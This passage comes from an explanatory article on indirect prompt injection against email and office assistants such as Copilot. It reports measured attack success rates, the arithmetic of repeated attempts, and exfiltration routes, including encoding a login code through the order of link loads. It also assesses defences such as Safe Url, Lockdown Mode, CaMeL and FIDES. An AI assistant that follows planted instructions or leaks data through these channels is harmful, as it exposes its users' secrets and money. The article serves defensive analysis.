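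The participants succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3% of attempts. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so the participants weren't running out of ideas. Because the participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, Dziemian and colleagues regard the rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind. They add that even a low rate matters when an assistant reads thousands of outside items a day.

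Some developers publish their own measurements in a *system card*, a report on a model's tests. For its July 2026 Claude Opus 5 card, Anthropic tested models with attacks from a Gray Swan competition held earlier that year. Against Opus 5, an attacker succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within fifteen. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of OpenAI's model at the time, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%.

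Anthropic also tested its models in a web browser, with ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios. Without safeguards, 3.7% of the attempts against Opus 5 succeeded. With all safeguards on, none did. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* also cites OpenAI's admission that injection may never be fully solved. The test is too small to settle whether browser-based injection has been solved. If each attempt independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, all 1,290 would still fail more than a quarter of the time.

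A model's measured resistance to prompt injection depends heavily on the test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks typed directly into the chat but on 3.77% of those hidden in content it processed. Luna, another version of GPT-5.6, did better than Sol on the hidden attacks, failing on 2.94%, but much worse than Sol in Anthropic's test, where 43.9% of attackers succeeded against it within fifteen attempts. The newer GPT-6 Sol still failed on nearly 3% of indirect attacks in OpenAI's testing, according to Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026).

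Newer independent results, published by Gray Swan in December 2026, show that a vendor's choice of model can matter a great deal. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time within fifteen attacks. Anthropic's models were close behind, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 was the most vulnerable at 94.3%.

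A low attack success rate may understate a model's vulnerability when the attacks were written for other models, as in Anthropic's fifteen-attempt test. *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, September 2026) reports that a standard fixed attack never worked on two versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna. An attacker model the researchers trained for the purpose succeeded within ten attempts in 45.0% of test cases against Terra and 93.8% against Luna. It also succeeded in 47.3% of cases against GPT-6 Luna, which wasn't used in its training. The tests were all simulations, and the researchers didn't test Opus 5.

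No comparable figure for Copilot appears to be public. Its filters might make it more resistant to injection than its underlying model, but its access to mail and files gives an attacker more ways to try.

### From one attempt to many

A small success rate can still give an attacker good odds if he can keep trying. Suppose each planted message succeeds with probability *p*, so it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the messages are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

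1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

For *p* = 1% and *k* = 100, the chance that every message fails is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success. A rate near 1% is realistic for a well-defended product. Anthropic measured 1.4% for Opus 4.5 in its browser assistant with improved safeguards, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a rate of about 1% as a meaningful risk. For a better than even chance of success, an attacker needs 69 messages at a 1% rate and 347 at 0.2%.

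Independence means that you can't use the result of one message to predict the result of the next. The published tests don't support this. The table compares measured results with the formula's predictions from the success rate of a single attempt. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, those for Terra from Yin and colleagues, and the rest from Anthropic's card.

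| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured | Predicted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Almost 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18.3% | 10 | 45.0% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

Every measured figure is lower than the prediction, probably because some situations are much easier to attack than others. If a message works 2% of the time in half of all situations and never in the other half, its average success rate is 1%. But in a randomly chosen situation, at least one of 100 attempts succeeds only 43% of the time, because no attempt works in half of the situations. The formula therefore tends to overestimate the benefit of repeated attempts against one target.

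But a real attacker can test messages on his own Copilot account and send the victim only one that has already worked. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. For a message chosen this way, *p* could be closer to 50% than to 0.5%, although the victim's mailbox will differ from the attacker's. The victim might then receive only two or three emails.

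He can also write to many people. If he sends one message to each of 1,000 employees and *p* is 1%, he can expect ten successes on average, even if the results aren't independent. They probably aren't, since all the employees use the same model and filters, so the message might work on far more than ten people or on none.

The defender can also break the assumption by noticing failed attempts. Suppose a company detects each failed message with probability *d* and then shuts the attacker out for good. Even with unlimited messages, his chance of ever succeeding is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*). If *d* is 10%, his chance is about 9% when *p* is 1%, and about 2% when *p* is 0.2%. Lowering *p* therefore greatly reduces a patient attacker's chance of ever getting in, whereas without detection it would only delay him.

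This depends on the company being able to shut the attacker out, but he can easily get a new email address. Detection is still worth the effort. David C recommends logging enough to notice failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably have to refine his attack and may reveal himself while doing so.

### Could a low success rate be enough?

The opposing argument is that prompt injection doesn't have to be eliminated if it becomes difficult enough. Spam filters let some messages through, and people still find email usable. A criminal who needs hundreds of attempts to fool an assistant, and risks detection with each one, may prefer ordinary phishing.

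Recent progress gives this argument some support. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, Anthropic's figure for attack success within fifteen attempts fell from 5.5% to 2.0%. In its coding test, the share of successful attempts fell from 7.03% to 0.56%, although the attacker had trained on earlier models. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI uses to find weaknesses before release, and reports that OpenAI's latest models have saturated the common robustness tests. Anthropic adds that real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking, and that repeated attempts raise their chance of being detected.

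The improvement isn't uniform, however. On the same fifteen-attempt test, the figure for OpenAI's best model fell only from 20.8% to 20.0% between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Attacks can also become cheaper. The attacker model that Yin and colleagues trained worked on models it hadn't encountered in training, and Cato used AI agents to help find ReLeak. Gray Swan's competition in late 2025 offered $40,000 in prizes and produced 8,648 successful attacks, or less than five dollars each. That understates the true cost, because many attacks were variations on one another and the participants' time was worth something, but it doesn't suggest that successful injections were expensive.

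Better evidence would come from testing a whole product with its safeguards on. The attackers would know the defences and could adapt to them. The testers would record the time and money each success took and how many failed attempts the defender noticed. They would also check whether a message that worked on one customer worked on others, and for how long. If each success cost more than a stolen mailbox is worth to a criminal, and this remained true as attackers' tools improved, the opposing case would be strong.

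Tests of this kind have begun. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, describes a three-week public bounty for indirect injections against production agent *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to its tools. Several AI developers are sponsoring it. Nasr and colleagues point out that failing to break a defence in such a test doesn't prove the defence sound.

Microsoft could run the same test on Copilot and publish the results, along with how many legitimate emails its filters block. Replaying old planted emails wouldn't be enough, because a fixed set of known attacks is the easiest test to pass.

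## What it would take to close every exit

If the data has no way out, a prompt injection that succeeds one time in a hundred still leaks nothing. A deterministic block holds however often an attacker tries, so the success rates in the published tests don't matter for theft through a closed channel.

A block is also easy to test. An engineer can put a forbidden image address in an answer, open the page and check whether the browser requests the image. The test doesn't need a successful injection and can run automatically before every release. No similar test can show whether a classifier will catch the next planted email.

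Users can often give up the exfiltration channel more easily than the other two elements of Willison's trifecta. Maria wants Copilot to read both her own mail and mail from strangers, but she gains little when it loads a picture from a stranger's server.

### Blocking one by one and refusing by default

All of this holds only for the requests that a block covers. A vendor can block only the requests it knows to be dangerous, or allow only those it has shown to be safe. The first policy leaves overlooked routes open, while the second closes them, and an oversight under the second usually results in a missing image and a user complaint.

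A Content Security Policy already blocks whatever it doesn't explicitly allow, but it covers only what the browser loads on one page. Many other programs handle Copilot's output, and a policy for the whole product would have to cover all of them.

| Route | What sends the request | What refusal by default would require |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures, fonts and links in an answer | The user's browser | A short allowlist on every page that shows Copilot's output, and a check on every link |
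| Link previews | The messaging app's servers | No previews for messages that an assistant wrote |
| Saved files | Background services | No contact with outside addresses in files that Copilot made |
| Web requests and other tools | Copilot's servers | A check on every call, including repeats |
| Code that the model runs | The sandbox | No network route, including DNS and the underlying machine |
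| Relays | Another service on an allowed domain | No way for Copilot's output to reach a service that fetches supplied addresses |

The difficulty is partly that different teams run these programs, and an engineer who adds thumbnails to OneDrive may have no reason to think about Copilot. Microsoft could mark everything Copilot writes and block its other services from contacting addresses in marked files and messages. That could have stopped ReLeak's saved-file attack even if nobody knew in advance which background service would make the request.

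Even a complete list of safe destinations doesn't limit what the assistant sends to them. Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, tested a coding agent that had to upload a status report to an approved service. Planted text contained instructions to send a secret to the same service. A sandbox with no network access prevented every harm they measured, but the agent then completed only 6 of 8 harmless runs in one experiment and 12 of 24 in another. When a separate program delivered approved requests for the agent, both the reports and the secrets got through again.

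They also tried approving only exact report texts, which stopped both attacks but rejected harmless formatting differences until they loosened the comparison. These were small tests on a single model, but the problem is general. An assistant that is allowed to email a customer can write almost anything in a message to that approved destination.

### OpenAI's rule for links

OpenAI approves individual addresses instead of whole domains. ChatGPT may automatically open an address only if OpenAI's crawler, a program that collects public web pages, has already recorded it. An address containing Maria's login code would fail this check because nobody had published it and the crawler has no access to users' conversations. ChatGPT would then have to try another site or show the user a warning.

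OpenAI says it doesn't simply trust well-known sites because many of them redirect visitors elsewhere, and because a strict list of sites would produce so many warnings that people would learn to click through them. Checking the exact address also deals with relays like those in EchoLeak and SearchLeak, since the full address, with the secret inside it, would have been new even though the domain was familiar.

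OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says the mechanism, called Safe Url, also covers searches and page visits by the company's research agent and navigation in its Atlas browser. When Safe Url detects that ChatGPT is about to send information from the conversation to a third party, it either blocks the request or shows the user the information and asks for approval.

A rule like this works only where developers apply it. According to Embrace The Red, the ChatGPT apps for macOS and iOS lacked OpenAI's earlier version. Rehberger considers uneven adoption the remaining practical risk, because some developers at a large company may not know the protection exists.

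### What the choice of an address reveals

The rule stops the model from writing a secret into an address, but the model still chooses which address to load. Suppose a simpler rule let an assistant load only addresses that already appear in an email, without changing them. The outsider's email contains ten addresses on his own server, one for each digit from 0 to 9. To send Maria's code, the model loads the address for the code's first digit, then the address for its second, and so on. The outsider can read the code from the order of requests in his server's log, even though none of the addresses contains it.

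A choice among *N* equally likely options conveys log₂(*N*) bits, so each load reveals log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits. A six-digit code contains log₂(1,000,000), or about 19.9 bits, so six loads are exactly enough to send it. The table extends the calculation to larger sets of addresses and to an email of 2,000 characters, assuming 36 possible characters and no compression.

| Addresses to choose from | Bits per load | Loads for a six-digit code | Loads for the email |
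|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 3.3 | 6 | 3,113 |
| 36 | 5.2 | 4 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 2 | 1,038 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 1 | 519 |

Such a rule therefore protects long documents well, because an attacker needs thousands of requests to steal a contract, and a vendor could easily notice or forbid that many. It is much weaker for short secrets such as login codes, which take only a handful of requests to steal.

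Rehberger suggests that the assistant shouldn't visit the same address twice in a session. If each of ten addresses stands for one digit, the model then couldn't spell a code with a repeated digit. Requests may also arrive out of order, so that the outsider learns only which addresses the model loaded. Ten addresses allow 1,024 combinations, so about a thousand codes would remain possible. But sixty addresses, one for each digit in each position, would get around both obstacles. Limiting the total number of loads is more dependable, because *k* loads from *N* addresses can reveal only about *k* × log₂(*N*) bits, apart from anything their timing reveals.

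Researchers have used this method against ChatGPT. *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* describes how the ZombieAgent attack gave the agent a ready-made address for each letter and digit, which let it send data out one character at a time. OpenAI then restricted which links from an email ChatGPT may open, with an exception for links in a well-known public index. The attack is now harder but still possible. Rehberger points out that anyone with a fairly large website probably already has 36 indexed pages, one for each letter and digit.

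To remove the leak completely, the vendor has to keep private data from affecting any request that an outsider can see. For example, the assistant could read stored copies of web pages, so that its choice of page never reaches the outsider's server.

OpenAI already offers a ChatGPT setting that works this way. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional mode that limits browsing to stored pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. The mode also turns off some features entirely because OpenAI couldn't give a strong deterministic guarantee for them. OpenAI launched it for organisations in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June.

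Lockdown Mode is the nearest thing to refusal by default in a widely used assistant, but it deliberately lets administrators allow chosen apps, and chosen actions within them, because some organisations can't work without them. If one of those actions can send a message to an outsider, an attacker can use it to exfiltrate data.

### Tracking where data came from

A less drastic approach is to allow or block each action based on where the data behind it came from. CaMeL, published in 2025 by researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, and Microsoft Research's FIDES both do this. Ordinary software outside the model makes the decision, so manipulating the model doesn't change it.

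*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL divides the work between two models. Suppose Maria asks an assistant to summarise Monday's meeting notes and send the summary to her colleague Tom. The planning model sees her request and a description of the tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program that finds the notes, has a second, quarantined model summarise them, and sends the summary to Tom. The quarantined model reads the notes but can't use any tools.

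Planted text in the notes can distort the summary and influence which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a new step, such as a search for login codes. While the program runs, CaMeL records where each piece of data came from and checks that data against security policies before every tool call. A policy might forbid sending private data to anyone who isn't entitled to read it.

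FIDES lets the model plan one step at a time. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how the software gives each piece of data two labels, one for whether its source is trusted and one for who may read it. When the agent combines data, it combines the labels too, so one untrusted source makes the result untrusted. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one file, and Ben, Cara and Dan may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a text made from both.

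FIDES checks the labels against a policy before a tool runs. One basic policy permits consequential actions only when the decision and the data behind them are trusted. Another permits a message only if every recipient is allowed to read everything in it.

A single outside email could therefore block much of what the agent tries to do next. FIDES reduces this problem by storing the email in a variable, which the planning model can pass to a tool without seeing its contents. If the planner needs to know whether the email asks for a meeting, a quarantined model can read it but answer only yes or no. An outsider who fools that model can change the answer but can't send the planner new instructions.

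FIDES guarantees that the agent won't directly send data where the policy forbids it. The guarantee doesn't cover what an outsider could infer from the order or timing of the agent's tool calls. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would require forbidding almost any publicly visible action after the agent has read something private.

### What the guarantees cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with planted attacks. 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, but none succeeded with the policies switched on. The next table shows the share of tasks each agent completed without an attack.

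| Task area | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Simple average | 84% | 42% | 50% |

FIDES completed far fewer tasks with the policy in place, although its drop was smaller than an ordinary agent's under the same kind of policy. Part of the drop came from GPT-4o's trouble with the variables, and o1, a stronger model, raised the travel result from 41% to 68%. Other failures were intentional, because many of the banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is designed to prevent.

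CaMeL seems to have reduced task completion much less. Singh and Srinivasa cite a result in which an agent completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with CaMeL, compared with 84% without it. But the two designs' results can't be compared fairly, because the teams tested them under different conditions and the choice of policy matters a great deal. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that an agent completed only 33.2% of harmless tasks under FIDES's policy, 62.5% under another policy based on where data came from, and 83.7% with only the benchmark's built-in defence. That team enforced the FIDES policy through its own system, so the low figure may not reflect FIDES as Microsoft designed it.

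*Data Leakage Prevention in Agentic Applications via Preemptive Hardening* (2026) warns that a defence that is too strict can also lead a blocked agent to make up an answer instead of stopping. Defences can require more computation as well. For agents that operate a computer, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) measured a token overhead of 1.88 times for a CaMeL-based design and 29.6 times for one based on FIDES, which called the planner again at every step.

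The guarantees can also fail when one agent hands work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. The coordinating agent included text from the database in its request to a third agent, which treated the whole request as if it came from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. Sending instructions and data separately stopped the attack. In a wider test, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected individually and 0.0% with the separate channels. The strongest models became only modestly less useful.

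### Would these designs have protected Maria?

Neither design would automatically have protected Maria's login code. She had asked for a summary of the morning's mail, so the correct plan was to read the emails, summarise them and show her the result. A quarantined model reading the payroll service's email and the outsider's together could still have put the code into an image address in its summary. The plan would not have changed, and the agent would have called no forbidden tool. The chat window would have sent the code when it loaded the image.

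Costa and colleagues normally treat replies to the user as harmless and check only tool calls, though they say their system can check replies too. Copilot would need that check unless its window loaded nothing from outside. Tracking data therefore doesn't replace closing the channels through which an answer can leak.

Microsoft doesn't appear to have announced FIDES for Copilot. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced it in May as an experimental, optional feature of Agent Framework, a kit for developers who build their own agents. This version treats a tool's output as trusted and public if the developer forgets to label it. Missing one label can therefore leave a gap, much as omitting one channel from a list of blocked routes can. Microsoft is asking developers whether it should reverse that default.

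Microsoft's general advice is also cautious. *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* lists information-flow control, the family of methods that includes FIDES, as one of ten layers of defence. It warns that using several layers adds complexity and can slow a system down.

### Harms that need no exit

Even if Microsoft closed every channel through which private data could leave Copilot, an outsider's email could still change what Copilot tells the user. If a user asked for a supplier's bank details, text planted in the email could make Copilot give the outsider's account number instead. The user would then send the money to the outsider. Asking the user to approve the payment wouldn't help, because they would believe the number was right.

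CaMeL and FIDES don't prevent this either. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an email could make the quarantined model return an empty summary while the agent follows its plan correctly. A stricter policy could let the agent pass only trusted data to tools, but then the agent couldn't send Maria's manager a summary of a customer's complaint.

Prompt injection can also make an assistant take unwanted actions. Microsoft gives the example of an assistant that sends phishing links to the user's colleagues. The messages pass the usual checks for forged senders because they come from the user's account. An assistant could also delete files or, as in CoSnitch, save planted text to its memory, without sending the outsider any data. Closing exfiltration channels does little to stop such actions, but CaMeL and FIDES can block them because they check each action before the agent takes it, even when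 no data would leave.

Vendors also rely on users to approve risky actions, but this protection weakens with use. Costa and colleagues warn of confirmation fatigue, in which people who see too many requests stop reading them.

### What users would lose

Some restrictions, such as removing links from flowcharts, leave Copilot almost as useful as before. Others affect whether people can trust its answers. If Copilot showed no outside links, a user couldn't easily check a claim against its source. Microsoft could mostly avoid this problem by having the model cite a source by number and letting the application fill in the original address. The model could then leak data only through its choice of source, and only if the user clicked.

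Under a stricter policy such as OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, users lose live web access, images in answers, Deep Research, Agent Mode, live connectors and file downloads. OpenAI says most people don't need the setting and intends it for users such as executives and security teams. Without live connectors, a company that bought an assistant to search its mail and files would lose much of its reason for using one.

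Restricting the data instead of the exits has drawbacks too. Microsoft (2025) describes a control in Purview, its data protection service, that stops Copilot from answering when a prompt contains sensitive data. An accountant who pastes in a customer's card number while asking a legitimate question might get no answer.

Such controls also have to work as described. Underhill's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* (2026) reports that a bug first identified in January 2026 let Copilot Chat summarise emails labelled confidential, even where an organisation had set rules to prevent it.

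With FIDES's labels, a product could reduce these losses by applying the strictest limits only after untrusted text has entered the conversation. Someone working only with internal documents would keep every feature. But Microsoft says that in its current version, once untrusted text enters the context, the rest of the run counts as untrusted unless the developer explicitly removes that text. Maria's inbox is full of mail from customers and suppliers, so she would spend most of her day under the strictest limits.
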